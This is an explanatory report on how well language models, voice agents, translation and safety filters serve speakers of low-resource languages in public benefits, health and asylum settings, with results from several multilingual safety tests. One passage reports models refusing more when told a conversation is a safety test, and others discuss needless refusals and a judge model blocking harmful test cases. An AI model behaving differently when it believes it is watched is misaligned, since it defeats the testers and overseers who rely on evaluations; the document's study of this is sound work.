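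Whether workers fluent in English gain more from a language model than other workers probably depends on the job. A tool that drafts English text is useful in an export office but of little use on a building site, where an electrician might need spoken instructions in Bhojpuri. Researchers could test this by giving the same tool to a random half of the workers in each job and comparing the gains of fluent English speakers with those of other workers.

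## Public benefits, official forms and asylum claims

A widow in Bihar who speaks Maithili may be entitled to a pension without knowing it. A chatbot could tell her that the pension exists and which papers she needs. A voice agent could fill in the application while she answers its questions over the phone. The welfare office could also have a language model read her application and recommend whether to pay. In 2023 Nicholas and Bhatia worried mainly about using models to decide claims, but in India the other two uses are further along.

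The later in an application a mistake happens, the harder it is to correct. If a chatbot tells an applicant to bring the wrong document, she may find out at the office and come back with the right one. If a voice agent records the wrong phone number, the form looks complete, and the office cannot reach her to correct it. If a model wrongly recommends refusal and the office follows it, she has to appeal, perhaps in a language she cannot read.

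### What India has in service

Bhashini, the Indian government's language platform, supplies speech recognition, translation and synthetic speech to other public services, so that departments can offer more languages without building their own models. It does not decide claims. According to News On AIR (2026), the public broadcaster's news site, Bhashini runs more than 350 models, serves more than 500 government websites and performs over 15 million inferences a day. It covers 36 languages in text and 23 in speech.

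An inference is a single run of a model, so 15 million inferences represent fewer than 15 million conversations. A spoken question takes at least four if it needs speech recognition, translation into English, translation back and synthetic speech. Much of the traffic may also come from translating web pages. The national portal for complaints about public services, which accepts complaints in 22 languages, is a better guide to how many people depend on Bhashini. About 250,000 complainants a year use this multilingual service, according to the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office.

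Other government services use conversational programs, including the UMANG app, which runs hundreds of services this way according to *Inspect India Evals*. Some of the larger projects are still plans. In October 2026, a minister in the southern state of Karnataka said it should use Bhashini to simplify more than 700 services (Webindia123's *Karnataka to leverage Bhashini AI to deliver citizen services in local languages* (2026)).

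Official accounts of Bhashini give the number of models, languages and inferences, but no error rates. When a member of parliament asked about progress, the answer listed 246 million pairs of translated sentences but not the accuracy of the translations (Ministry of Education, *AI Language Assamese and Other Languages*, 2026). *Building an Open and Responsible Voice Technology Ecosystem* (Kaur, Mathew and colleagues, 2026), a policy report with a foreword by Bhashini's chief executive, Amitabh Nag, acknowledges more weaknesses in Indian speech technology in general. It says that models perform inconsistently across languages and accents, especially for rural and marginalised speakers, and that the available tests are inadequate.

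The closest substitute for an official error rate comes from tests of IndicConformer, one of the speech recognition systems in the hiring section's table. AI4Bharat, the research centre in Chennai that developed IndicConformer, also managed data for Bhashini (AI4Bharat, *DMU Data Report*, 2022). In *SraVaani 1.0* (2026), Pulikodan, Basu and colleagues compared IndicConformer with SraVaani, their own system for 65 Indian languages and dialects. The table below gives word error rates.

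| Language | Test audio | IndicConformer (%) | SraVaani (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 52 hours | 13.8 | 14.0 |
| Bengali | 32 hours | 22.7 | 19.8 |
| Konkani | 11 minutes | 53.5 | 54.7 |
| Santali | 7 minutes | 57.9 | 57.3 |
| Tulu | 7 minutes | 75.3 | 57.3 |
| Nyishi | 8 minutes | no output | 93.9 |

IndicConformer officially supports Konkani and Santali, which are among the 22 languages listed in India's constitution, but not Tulu or Nyishi. For Tulu, which people speak in Karnataka, the researchers set IndicConformer to a supported language that uses the same script. SraVaani's median error rate was 50.65 per cent across 32 languages that none of the rival systems supports.

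A few minutes of audio can give only a rough error rate. The Hindi and Bengali figures also average several collections, including some clear recordings of people reading aloud, so differences in the recordings account for part of the gap. However, SraVaani had an advantage in the smaller languages because it was trained on speech collected in the same way as the test recordings. These results don't test Bhashini itself, which hosts many models and may use better ones.

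Error rates also vary within India's larger languages. Bhogale and colleagues averaged the error rates of four systems in each district and found a range from about 4 per cent in Nainital, in the north, to 44 per cent in Mannarakkat, in the south. A voice service that works well in Delhi could therefore work badly in another state, even if it officially supports the local language.

In Swissnex's *Language AI Helps Include People Across Digital, Language and Literacy Divides*, Nag argues for deploying early, learning from users and improving continuously. Early deployment could help with collecting data. When Bhashini started, it had no data for low-resource languages, and fieldworkers had to record and translate spoken descriptions of pictures. Nag says that people contribute more once they see a benefit, such as being able to search for jobs in their own language (IANS's *Data key to take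 language AI to every citizen* (2026)). But the first users also encounter the most errors, which matter far more when someone is claiming a pension than when she is browsing job adverts.

### How errors add up in a voice assistant

Suppose the widow phones an assistant and asks in Maithili which papers she needs for her pension. The assistant might work in five steps:

1. A speech recognition program turns her question into text.
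2. A translation program puts the text into English, the language of the official rules.
3. A search program finds the rule that applies to her.
4. A language model writes an answer based on the rule.
5. The assistant translates the answer into Maithili and reads it aloud.

Each step can go wrong. The first may mishear the name of her district, and the third may then find the rules of another state. The translation steps have particular trouble with legal wording. For *MILPaC* (2023), law students judged machine translations of legal text into Indian languages. They found that Google's and Microsoft's programs frequently left passages untranslated, while IndicTrans, an Indian system, often mistranslated legal terms. Current programs are probably better, but a caller would find it hard to notice that a fluent translation had confused "dependant" with "heir".

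If each step is right with probability *p*, and errors at different steps are independent, the chance that all *n* steps are right is

$$P(\text{all right}) = p^n$$

The table is an illustration with invented accuracies. The middle column covers the first four steps and assumes that the last one never fails.

| Each step right | All four steps right | All five steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 96% | 95% |
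| 95% | 81% | 77% |
| 90% | 66% | 59% |
| 85% | 52% | 44% |

When a call involves four steps, a Hindi speaker whose assistant is right 95 per cent of the time at each step gets a fully correct result in about 81 per cent of calls. For a Maithili speaker whose assistant is right 85 per cent of the time at each step, the figure is about 52 per cent, so a gap of ten percentage points at each step becomes a gap of 29 points in fully correct calls.

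Real errors are seldom independent. With 95 per cent accuracy at each of four steps, overall accuracy can range from 80 per cent, if no call fails at more than one step, to 95 per cent, if the same calls fail at every step, perhaps because of a bad phone line. With 85 per cent accuracy at each step, the range is 40 to 85 per cent. Later steps can also repair earlier mistakes, as when a search finds the right pension despite a misspelled word. Developers therefore have to test the whole chain to know how well an assistant works.

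### Finding the right benefit

Without a voice assistant, claimants may have only an app that many of them cannot use. India's official myScheme app helps people find welfare schemes, but it works only in English and Hindi, and users must fill in a long form. C R, Voora and colleagues (2025) developed a voice assistant, Prabodhini, and compared it with myScheme in *First Impressions from Comparing Form-Based and Conversational Interfaces for Public Service Access*. Prabodhini uses GPT-4o, retrieves its information from the myScheme website, and works in English, Hindi, Tamil and Telugu.

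The participants were 15 low-paid workers at a university in southern India, mostly cleaners and security guards. Twelve spoke Telugu and three Hindi. Only two completed the myScheme form without help. One question was whether they worked in the "organised" or "unorganised" sector, and they did not know which applied to them. The schemes the form then suggested were often irrelevant or unavailable in their state. With Prabodhini, one man only had to say which village he came from and that he wanted to open a stationery shop, and he got a list of schemes and their conditions.

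Participants preferred Prabodhini. The researchers measured how long people took and how usable they found each app, but did not grade the answers for accuracy. All 15 participants tried to find a scheme, but only two went on to check eligibility or how to apply, where a wrong detail would matter most. The study was small, and the developers were testing their own product, although they did not tell participants which app was theirs.

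Still, most of these Telugu speakers could not use myScheme, and language model errors were not the cause. An assistant that is sometimes wrong could leave them better informed than an official app they cannot read.

### Filling in a form by phone

More than half of the women in the poorest fifth of Indian households cannot read, so someone usually has to fill in forms for them. Often this is a health worker who already spends much of her day on paperwork. *FormBharo* (Dalmia, Midha and Doshi, 2026) describes a voice agent that could take over some of this work. ARMMAN, an Indian charity, is piloting it in rural Maharashtra to enrol low-income, Hindi-speaking mothers in a programme of care before and after birth. The charity's form resembles many official ones. It asks for the mother's name, district and clinic, the stage of her pregnancy or her child's date of birth, her phone numbers and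 the last four digits of her Aadhaar (national identity) number.

FormBharo uses language models for only part of the job. After a speech recognition program transcribes the mother's answer, one model picks out the information the form needs. Ordinary software then checks that information against fixed rules. For example, a phone number must have ten digits and a birth date must be in the past. If an answer breaks a rule, the agent asks again. The software also chooses the next question, and a second language model phrases it. The agent ends the call if it cannot get a valid district after several tries, but it can go on without the clinic's name.

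To test the system without using real callers' data, Dalmia and colleagues invented five mothers and wrote 240 calls covering different routes through the form. Five women aged 18 to 35, all native Hindi speakers, recorded the answers for each call once in good conditions, once with background noise, once at a different distance from the microphone and once at a different speed, giving 960 calls. The table shows the percentage of fields correct at the end of a call for four of the eleven language models tested. Scribe, Saaras and Nova are speech recognition programs.

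| Language model | Perfect transcripts | Scribe v2 | Saaras v3 | Nova-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100.0 | 92.5 | 90.7 | 87.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.7 | 93.0 | 91.6 | 84.5 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 92.8 | 91.8 | 90.4 | 83.4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 99.6 | 58.7 | 90.9 | 86.1 |

The best models made no mistakes when given perfect transcripts, but with real speech the best combination, Gemini Pro with Scribe, got 93.5 per cent of fields right. Most of the errors evidently began with the transcription, since Mistral's model was seven points behind Gemini 3.5 Flash on perfect transcripts but less than one point behind with Scribe's transcripts.

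GLM-5.1's results show why developers need to test the parts together. The model did well with two of the speech recognition programs, but its score fell by 41 points with Scribe, the program that worked best for most other models. The rule-based software also corrected some errors, such as numbers that Gemini 3 Flash sometimes returned in the wrong format.

Even word error rate, the usual measure of transcription, was misleading. It counts any difference in how a program writes a word or number as an error, so the five speech recognition programs had rates between 83 and 101 per cent. When Dalmia and colleagues stopped counting variants that had the same meaning or sounded alike, the rates fell to between 5.5 and 12.7 per cent. Nova had the lowest rate before this change and the second-highest after it.

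The team chose Gemini 3.5 Flash with Scribe to pick out information, as it balanced accuracy, speed and cost. It was 92.5 per cent accurate, but a call covers between eight and eleven fields. If each field independently had a 92.5 per cent chance of being right, only 42 to 54 per cent of forms would be free of errors. The true share is probably higher, because mistakes are likely to cluster in hard answers such as unusual names.

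The test may also make FormBharo look worse than it is, because the recorded calls followed fixed scripts. A mother whose phone number came out with nine digits had no chance to repeat it, as she would in a real call. In other ways the test was too easy, since real callers change their minds halfway through an answer and may be in a noisy room and far from the microphone at the same time. The test covered only Hindi, so it does not show whether speakers of Marathi, the main language of Maharashtra, would fare worse.

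The fixed rules cannot catch a mistake that looks valid. If the program gets one digit wrong, the phone number still has ten digits, and the form accepts it. Repeating the number to the mother would let her correct it, but to keep the call short, the second language model has to move on without repeating her answer. Dalmia and colleagues warn that wrong entries could "delay or deny access" to care, and say wider use would need more rigorous testing and a way to confirm or correct what the agent has recorded.

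Whether such an agent helps overall depends on how many people it reaches and how many of its errors someone catches. As an invented example, suppose health workers have time to enrol 400 of 1,000 eligible mothers and make a serious mistake on 5 per cent of forms, so they enrol 380 correctly. A voice agent that reached 800 mothers and made a serious mistake on half of the forms would enrol 400 correctly, but it would also create 400 faulty records instead of 20, and many of the mothers affected would believe that they were enrolled. If the agent halved its mistakes by checking its answers with the caller, it would enrol 600 correctly. In practice, many errors on a form would do no harm.

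### Automated decisions on benefits

The best-known failures of automated welfare involved other kinds of software and are not evidence about language models or low-resource languages. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme wrongly demanded money from benefit recipients because it assumed they had earned their yearly income in equal fortnightly amounts. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a risk-scoring model that took nationality into account. Both did serious harm and show how hard it can be for claimants to challenge an automated system.

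The same is true of many failures in poorer countries. Global Voices describes Indian schools refusing free lunches to children who could not produce an Aadhaar number. A rule about identity documents caused these refusals and would have done so in any language. The World Bank found that governments in lower-income countries mostly use AI to make predictions rather than to process language.

A language model could be used in the process without formally deciding anything, for example to summarise a file, put urgent claims first or point out that two statements disagree. An official who reads only the summary will base the decision on what the model included. If the model works from a poor translation of a Quechua speaker's letter, it may leave out the sentence that shows she is eligible, and the official will not know that it is missing.

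Britain's Home Office has tested a language model that summarises transcripts of asylum interviews. Its 2025 evaluation found that 9 per cent of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript, and the Home Office removed these from the trial. Officials still made the asylum decisions. The trial did not compare applicants by language.

### Translation in asylum claims

Asylum decisions are especially sensitive to translation errors because officials often have little evidence besides the applicant's own account. They may compare her written statement with what she said in an interview and treat a difference as a sign that she is lying. A translation program can create such a difference even when every sentence reads naturally.

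In 2023 the news site Rest of World reported that an American court had refused the asylum claim of a Pashto-speaking refugee from Afghanistan because her written application did not match her interviews. She had said in the interviews that she was alone during a particular event, but the application suggested that other people were with her. A human translator later found that an automated translation tool had changed "I" to "we".

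This is one of the few cases that can be traced all the way from a wrong word to a refusal. Someone who read Pashto found the error by comparing the original with the translation. A single case cannot show how often this happens, and the tool dates from 2020 or earlier.

Better translation reduces the danger less than one might expect, because an asylum statement contains many details. Suppose it has 100 facts that an official could check against the interview, and a program translates each correctly 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it gets all 100 right is

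$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

At 99.9 per cent accuracy, the chance rises to about 90 per cent. Not every mistake would matter, and a careful official might ask about a discrepancy before drawing a conclusion. Human interpreters also make mistakes, but an applicant can ask an interpreter what he meant, while a program's mistake may stay in the file until someone who reads both languages checks it.

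Many applicants have no good alternative to AI translation. *Building Safer AI for All Languages* (Song, Cho and colleagues, 2026), an article published by the United Nations Development Programme, reports that refugees and migrants commonly use it for legal, medical and employment matters. The article also says that Migrasia, an organisation that works with migrants, has traced higher rates of worker exploitation to unreliable and costly AI in migrants' languages. It gives no figures or individual cases, so it does not show how large the harm is, but it does give reason to examine Migrasia's evidence.

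### From a wrong answer to a lost benefit

A wrong answer may cause someone to lose a benefit. If a widow reads in an assistant's answer that she has twelve months to apply, when the limit is six, she may apply too late. She may also bring the wrong document, for instance if "death certificate" is mistranslated as "medical certificate". She may lose only a bus fare if she can return the next day, but she may not come back if she has to travel for hours and give up a day's pay.

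Names cause trouble because official databases often have to match them exactly. When Dalmia and colleagues graded FormBharo, they reasonably accepted different spellings, such as "Laxmi" for "Lakshmi", but a computer that compares the form with an identity card may treat the two spellings as different people. A voice agent could therefore score well in such a test and still produce forms that another system rejects.

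Rigid rules already cause similar problems. Official online forms in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu have rejected valid surnames, which kept people from registering for exams, and registrars in Peru have refused Indigenous names (Undark's *When AI Doesn’t Understand You*). Language models did not cause these refusals, but more applications may fail for the same reason if an office adds a program that guesses how to spell a spoken name.

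Losses like these are seldom recorded as language errors. Someone wrongly told that she is ineligible never applies, so the welfare office has no file on her. If she applies with the wrong document, the file records only that a document was missing. If a voice agent misheard her name and the office kept only the transcript, she appears to have given the wrong name. Bhashini's daily total counts both correct and incorrect translations.

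Complaints are an imperfect way to find these cases. A person first has to suspect a mistake, which is difficult if she cannot read what the program wrote. If she then uses India's complaints portal in her own language, her complaint may pass through Bhashini too. To count the losses, an office would need to keep the original audio or text, have someone who knows the language compare a sample with the official forms, and follow those applications to a decision. It would also need to contact people who asked about a benefit but never applied.

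## Testing and technical protection in each language

Testing software in each language before people rely on it can find faults that complaints never reveal, but such tests are rare. Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues reviewed 207 studies of language model safety and found only 18 that meaningfully tested low-resource languages (*Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, 2026).

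### A health test written by local speakers

Because translated tests miss local knowledge, Microsoft Research India and two partner organisations built a new health test in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam for *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*. The work took place between June and August 2025 and had three stages:

1. Researchers interviewed five Indian health organisations, four of which already ran chatbots, about what people ask and what makes an answer useful.
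2. Fifteen native speakers wrote 810 questions that they might put to a doctor, nurse or pharmacist. They also adapted 260 English questions, taken from chatbot records, into each language.
3. Three models answered the 810 new questions, and 23 native speakers graded the answers for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. They also compared the answers in pairs and recorded their reasons aloud.

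Two of the questions would be unlikely to appear in a translated medical exam. One was whether women who wear jeans at night are less likely to have children. The other was whom to believe when older women in the family say a newborn needs to be breastfed immediately but the hospital's doctors prevent it.

The writers earned 10 rupees per question and the graders 20 rupees per task. If one person graded each answer and each pair once, these payments would total about 113,000 rupees, or roughly $1,300. Training and coordination would add to this. The five health organisations were unpaid.

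The human graders liked Qwen3 best, while GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred Sarvam-M. All of them put Llama 3.1 last. GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of about 0.13 with people's scores and 0.40 with those of a second model judge, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Two model judges can therefore agree with each other more than either does with the people the chatbot is for.

This does not prove that the human graders were right. They judged accuracy from general knowledge, without an answer key, and none of them was a clinician, so they too could have missed a fluently written mistake. The question writers were aged 19 to 36, mostly university-educated and used to chatbots. The method works well for finding out what such users ask and which answers they find useful, but a health service would still need clinicians to check the advice.

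### India's six tests

*Inspect India Evals* is public software that a department can run on a single powerful graphics processor, without paying for access to a commercial model. It contains six tests:

- **Exam:** translated multiple-choice questions in English and 15 other languages.
- **Bias:** questions that invite stereotypes about caste, religion, region and other traits.
- **Public services:** harmless questions, such as how to enrol in Aadhaar, mixed with requests for help with fraud.
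- **Harmful requests:** requests in English, Hindi, Tamil, Telugu and Bengali that a model should always refuse.
- **Pressure:** three-turn conversations in which the user keeps pushing for harmful help.
- **Indian knowledge:** open questions about law, history, health, farming and government.

The ministry has published results for five downloadable models. Higher percentages are better.

| Model | Exam | Bias | Public services | Harmful requests | Pressure | Indian knowledge |
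|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-M 24B | 46.2 | 60 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 60 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 32.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 30.0 | 40 | 60 | 100 | 60 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 80.6 | 60 | 20 | 100 | 40 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.2 | 40 | 40 | 100 | 60 | 20 |

These results come from a pilot with only five questions per test, or apparently five per language in the exam. Llama correctly answered none of the English exam questions and 60 per cent of the Gujarati ones, which must reflect chance or faulty scoring. The ministry compared the best and worst models on five of the tests and found a statistically significant difference only for public services.

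The perfect scores for refusing harmful requests are especially easy to misread. If a model wrongly answers a share *f* of harmful requests, the chance that it refuses all *n* requests in a test is

$$P(\text{all refused}) = (1-f)^n$$

A model that answers 45 per cent of harmful requests would still refuse every request in a five-request test about one time in twenty. To rule out a failure rate of 6 per cent or more with 95 per cent confidence, a tester needs about 50 refusals in a row, and to rule out 1 per cent or more, about 300. The tester needs that many in every language, because a model that refuses harmful requests in Hindi may still answer them in Tamil.

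Llama 3.1 also graded the answers to the open questions about India, although its own answers scored only 20 per cent. The ministry averages four of the tests into an "India Fairness Index". Gemma gets 83.1 per cent on this index and Sarvam-M gets 76.6, but the paper's abstract gives 80 for both. Gemma came first even though it got only a third of the exam questions right, and guessing would get a quarter right. A department choosing a model should look at the score on each test.

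The design of the public services test is still useful because it counts refusing a harmless question as a failure. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on the harmful requests but would not help someone asking about Aadhaar.

### Joint tests by governments

Government AI safety institutes and similar offices from eight countries and the European Union jointly tested two older downloadable models in ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*). Their native speakers checked the translated requests and graded the answers. On average, 85.1 per cent of one model's answers and 73.7 per cent of the other's were acceptable. Results in the other languages were within roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the English ones. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points on one type of harm, so the choice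 of model could matter more than the language.

The model judge disagreed with people on 15.0 per cent of the Telugu answers and 18.9 per cent of the Japanese ones, so a judge can be unreliable even in a language with plenty of digital text. It was wrong most often when an answer began with a warning but then gave harmful help. Staff who can check only some of a judge's decisions should start with answers that contain warnings.

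Native speakers could not fix every translated request. One Telugu question asked whether a man in Yokohama was somebody's father, and the model's reply shifted into English and discussed the life of the actress Reese Witherspoon. A Cantonese request about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was meant to test whether the model respected copyright, but the Canadian team graded answers under Canadian law, and the poem's copyright had already expired in Canada.

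The institutes did not share the work equally. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found that the institutes leading each joint exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, graded answers in the language tests. It later wrote fraud tasks for an exercise that tested AI agents in nine languages, reported in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026). No published record shows Kenya running a model in either exercise, though it may have been able to. Companies keep replacing their models, and Kenya would need its own computing power and model access to repeat the Swahili test each time.

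A model may also behave better in a test than in use. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) told four models that a conversation was a safety test. In five Indian languages, refusals of harmful requests rose by 14.4 percentage points, and refusals of harmless ones rose from 6.9 to 11.3 per cent. The effect may be smaller in other tests, because most are not labelled so openly, but testers should still make their requests look like ordinary messages.

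### Safety training in ten African languages

If a test shows that a model answers dangerous requests in Hausa, its developer can train it further on Hausa examples. *AfriGuard* provides examples in Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu.

The researchers used Grok 3, a commercial model, to write scenarios in English for each country, partly because other models sometimes refused to discuss the subjects. One scenario concerns fraudsters who pose as aid agencies for refugees in Goma, in eastern Congo. For each scenario, Grok wrote two harmless requests and two harmful ones, with suitable answers. The Goma requests include how to register a charity there and how to write a fake appeal from the UN's refugee agency. Pairing harmless requests with harmful ones discourages a model from refusing everything that mentions refugees. Three native speakers per language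 labelled the requests, and native speakers corrected machine translations of the text. The result was about 2,000 requests in each language.

The team then trained two small models in two ways. Plain training used only requests and good answers. Labelled training also taught the model to state whether a request was safe, and what kind of risk it posed, before answering. The table shows a model judge's scores from 0 to 100. Every column except English shows averages for the ten African languages.

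| Model | Training | Safety | Safety in English | Cultural understanding | Language quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfriqueQwen3.5 4B | None | 50.5 | 70.5 | 58.2 | 39.4 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 4B | Plain | 73.9 | 83.0 | 47.8 | 55.0 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 4B | Labelled | 38.5 | 65.0 | 32.9 | 19.1 |
| Tiny Aya Earth | None | 50.3 | 78.4 | 44.0 | 35.3 |
| Tiny Aya Earth | Plain | 68.7 | 84.4 | 43.8 | 47.3 |
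| Tiny Aya Earth | Labelled | 66.4 | 84.5 | 42.6 | 46.0 |

Plain training made both models safer. Much of the improvement came from replacing garbled, unhelpful replies with proper refusals or safer suggestions. The judge's instructions define both harmful help and needless refusals as unsafe, so the higher scores do not show how much each decreased.

The training did not teach the models more about local life. AfriqueQwen's score for cultural understanding fell ten points even with plain training, perhaps because it learned from answers Grok had written in English. Grok also wrote the test scenarios, so although they were new to the models, the gains may be smaller with messages from real users.

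Each model needed only one graphics processor. Most of the human work went into the data, which took 30 annotators and ten language coordinators. Finding a language model to judge the answers was also difficult. Claude Fable 5 failed to judge 71 per cent of the harmful African-language cases it received, apparently because its own safeguards blocked them. Gemini 3.8 Flash failed on 36 per cent of them, compared with 5 per cent in English. The team chose GPT-5.6 Sol, which almost never refused. Human reviewers of Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba answers agreed with at least 87 per cent of its labels.

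Lucas and colleagues argue that repairs after the main training are structurally ineffective. In low-resource languages, the models that developers use to score answers during safety training are right only 49 to 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance. *AfriGuard*'s results count against the strongest form of this argument, because its plain training used finished answers that people had checked and so needed no scoring model.

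Repairing only part of a model might take fewer resources. Banerjee and colleagues describe a method that finds and adjusts the roughly 3 per cent of a model's parameters most responsible for harmful answers in each language. It improved safety in ten languages, including Swahili, Bengali and Javanese, without lowering general exam scores. The method requires access to the model's parameters.

Many organisations could get safer results by choosing a different model instead of retraining a small one. Without this retraining, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 96.7 for safety in the African languages and Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 82.7, both above the best retrained small model. Retraining makes more sense for a service that has to run on its own equipment, such as one in a clinic without a reliable internet connection.

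### Filtering in the original language

Adding a safety filter is easier than training the chatbot further because a filter works with any chatbot, including a commercial one whose parameters the operator can't change. A filter can also be small. *AfriGuard* presents one with 270 million parameters that performed about as well on the paper's test as some models 30 times larger.

Like most multilingual filters, *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) is trained on translated English examples. It covers 46 languages, including seven low-resource African ones. Its translation instructions require Hindi in its own script and forbid Roman letters, even though most Hindi speakers who wrote to the Indian maternal-health charity used them. *CREST* (2025) reduces the cost further by training on 13 well-resourced languages and relying on similarities between languages to cover another 87. This should help languages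 with well-resourced relatives more than it helps Amharic.

To catch examples that are no longer harmful after translation, *CultureGuard* (2025) translates each example back into English and keeps it only if an English filter gives it the same label as before. This check does not require anyone who can read the language. It can miss a sentence that translates back well but that no native speaker would write.

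*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested filters in English and ten African languages. Models used questions from health workers, lawyers, religious leaders and other experts in six African countries to write safety rules for a chatbot, along with short conversations in which the chatbot followed or broke those rules. Google Translate then translated the rules and conversations into each language. The team dropped Tumbuka, a language of Malawi, because almost all the translations were unusable.

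They scored each filter with a measure called F1, which combines precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of rule-breaking conversations it catches:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The table shows the scores out of 100. In the middle column, the conversation was in an African language but the rules were in English.

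| Filter | All in English | African conversation, English rules | All in African languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3Guard | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| CultureGuard | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| DynaGuard | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |

In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, about half of the conversations broke the rules, so a filter that flagged every conversation would have a recall of 100 per cent and a precision of about 50 per cent, for an F1 score of 67. Only DynaGuard and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard clearly beat that score when everything was in African languages. Qwen3Guard fell well short of it, although its developers report that it covers 119 languages.

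The best filters apply rules that the operator writes for its own service. Both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard did better with English rules, even when the conversation was in Swahili or Zulu, while DynaGuard did better with translated rules, so an operator should test both English and translated rules. DeepSeek-3.1, a general model, scored 80.6 when both the rules and the conversations were in African languages, so a specialised filter may not be necessary.

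### Translating into English before filtering

An operator can also translate each message into English and use an English filter. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) compared this approach with classifying the original text, using abusive posts and comments in 17 languages. Translating first worked better in 13 of the 16 languages that had a classifier not trained on similar text. It worked better in only three of the seven languages that had a classifier trained on similar text in the same language.

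Translating into English first helped most in languages with more digital text and better translation, so it is least useful where filters are scarcest. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) shows that translation quality depends heavily on the model. Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4 out of 100 on sequences of African and South American languages, while the next-best model scored 43.7. Errors multiply when text passes through several languages, so a single translation into English should go better, but the gap between the models is large.

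When text is translated into English for filtering, a translation error can hide abuse, such as when the Basque insult "uso" becomes "dove". *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) warns that errors are especially likely with dialects, mixed languages and languages with complex word forms. Some language models also refuse to translate abusive text, so the filter checks the refusal instead of the original message. Training a model specifically to translate reduces these refusals but can make detection less accurate in low-resource languages.

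Suppose an English filter catches 90 per cent of dangerous messages, and translation keeps the danger visible in a share *q* of them. Translating first then catches

$$0.9 \times q$$

of the dangerous messages. If a filter that reads the original language catches 70 per cent, translating first is better only when *q* is above about 78 per cent. An operator can estimate *q* by having native speakers check a few hundred translations.

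Translating an answer before filtering it also adds a delay that grows with the answer's length. A hypothetical translator that writes 50 tokens a second would take six seconds to translate a 300-token answer, and the user would see nothing until the filter had read the translation. A filter that reads the original language avoids this delay.

### Safer designs for public services

Filters look for dangerous text, so they can miss a polite sentence with the wrong deadline that could make a widow lose her pension. Four design choices can reduce such errors, though the argument for them is based more on how the errors arise than on trials.

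The operator can restrict the assistant to answering from approved local documents, such as official rules or health guidelines, and have it say when it finds no answer there. This should make the assistant less likely to invent rules, though the Nepali health study did not establish by how much. The assistant can still pick the wrong passage or mistranslate the right one, and it will repeat any outdated information in the documents, as chatbots did with candidate lists in Sri Lanka.

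For deadlines and other conditions that decide a claim, the assistant could read out a passage that a person has translated in advance. A hundred passages in ten languages would mean 1,000 translations, and whenever a rule changed, someone would have to update the passage in all ten languages.

**Reading entries back.** A voice agent can repeat what it has recorded and ask the caller to confirm it. If it gets a share *a* of the entries right, and callers notice and correct a share *c* of the mistakes, the share right at the end is

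$$1-(1-a)(1-c)$$

In tests of FormBharo, the voice agent for enrolling mothers in Maharashtra, 92.5 per cent of entries were right. If callers corrected 80 per cent of the mistakes, this would rise to 98.5 per cent. For a form with ten entries and independent errors, the chance that all ten are right would rise from 46 to 86 per cent. The 80 per cent is a guess, and finding the true rate would require a trial in each language.

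Reading entries back to callers takes time, and callers may hang up. An agent can save time by repeating only the entries that ordinary software can't check, such as the digits of a phone number. Callers can't tell from hearing a name how the agent spelled it, so names need checking by text message or against an identity card.

**Admitting that a language is not supported.** A service that has not passed a test in Tulu can tell Tulu speakers so and give them another way to apply. Automatic language detection is risky here because programs confuse related languages. In the governments' joint test, models mixed Cantonese and Malay with similar languages. A recorded menu that lets callers choose their language is safer, and a native speaker can record the notice in an afternoon.

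Dropping support for a language altogether could leave its speakers worse off if they have no alternative. A service could instead offer only the tasks it has been tested on and passed in each language, for example telling people an office's opening hours in Tulu but not judging their eligibility.

Handing a user over to a person works only if that person speaks the user's language and receives the original message or recording, not just a machine translation. If a service takes 2,000 calls a day in Maithili and hands over one in ten, for ten minutes each, those calls take about 33 hours a day, enough work for about six people. A small office might have to share Maithili speakers with other departments.

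The service also needs rules for when to transfer a call to a person. Grimbly's tests showed that a model's own confidence is a poor guide in languages the model handles less well. Simpler triggers, such as a caller's request, two failed attempts at the same entry, or any mention of a danger sign in pregnancy, are easier to test.

### Dialects, speech and long conversations

A test covers only the variety of a language that its writers use. *AfriGuard* sets its Swahili scenarios in Kenya, Tanzania and Congo but lists Kenya as the country of its Swahili reviewers. Some of them might miss where Tanzanian usage differs. Lucas and colleagues report that even in English, tools for detecting harmful content become substantially less accurate across 50 dialects. Adding reviewers from each region would help, but test developers would still have to choose which dialects to leave out.

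All the tests of models and filters above start from written text, but many people who need a voice service cannot write. A filter that works on typed Bhojpuri may fail if a speech recognition program mistranscribes the name of a pesticide as a harmless word. Testers would have to play recordings of real speakers through the whole system, over ordinary phones, to find such failures.

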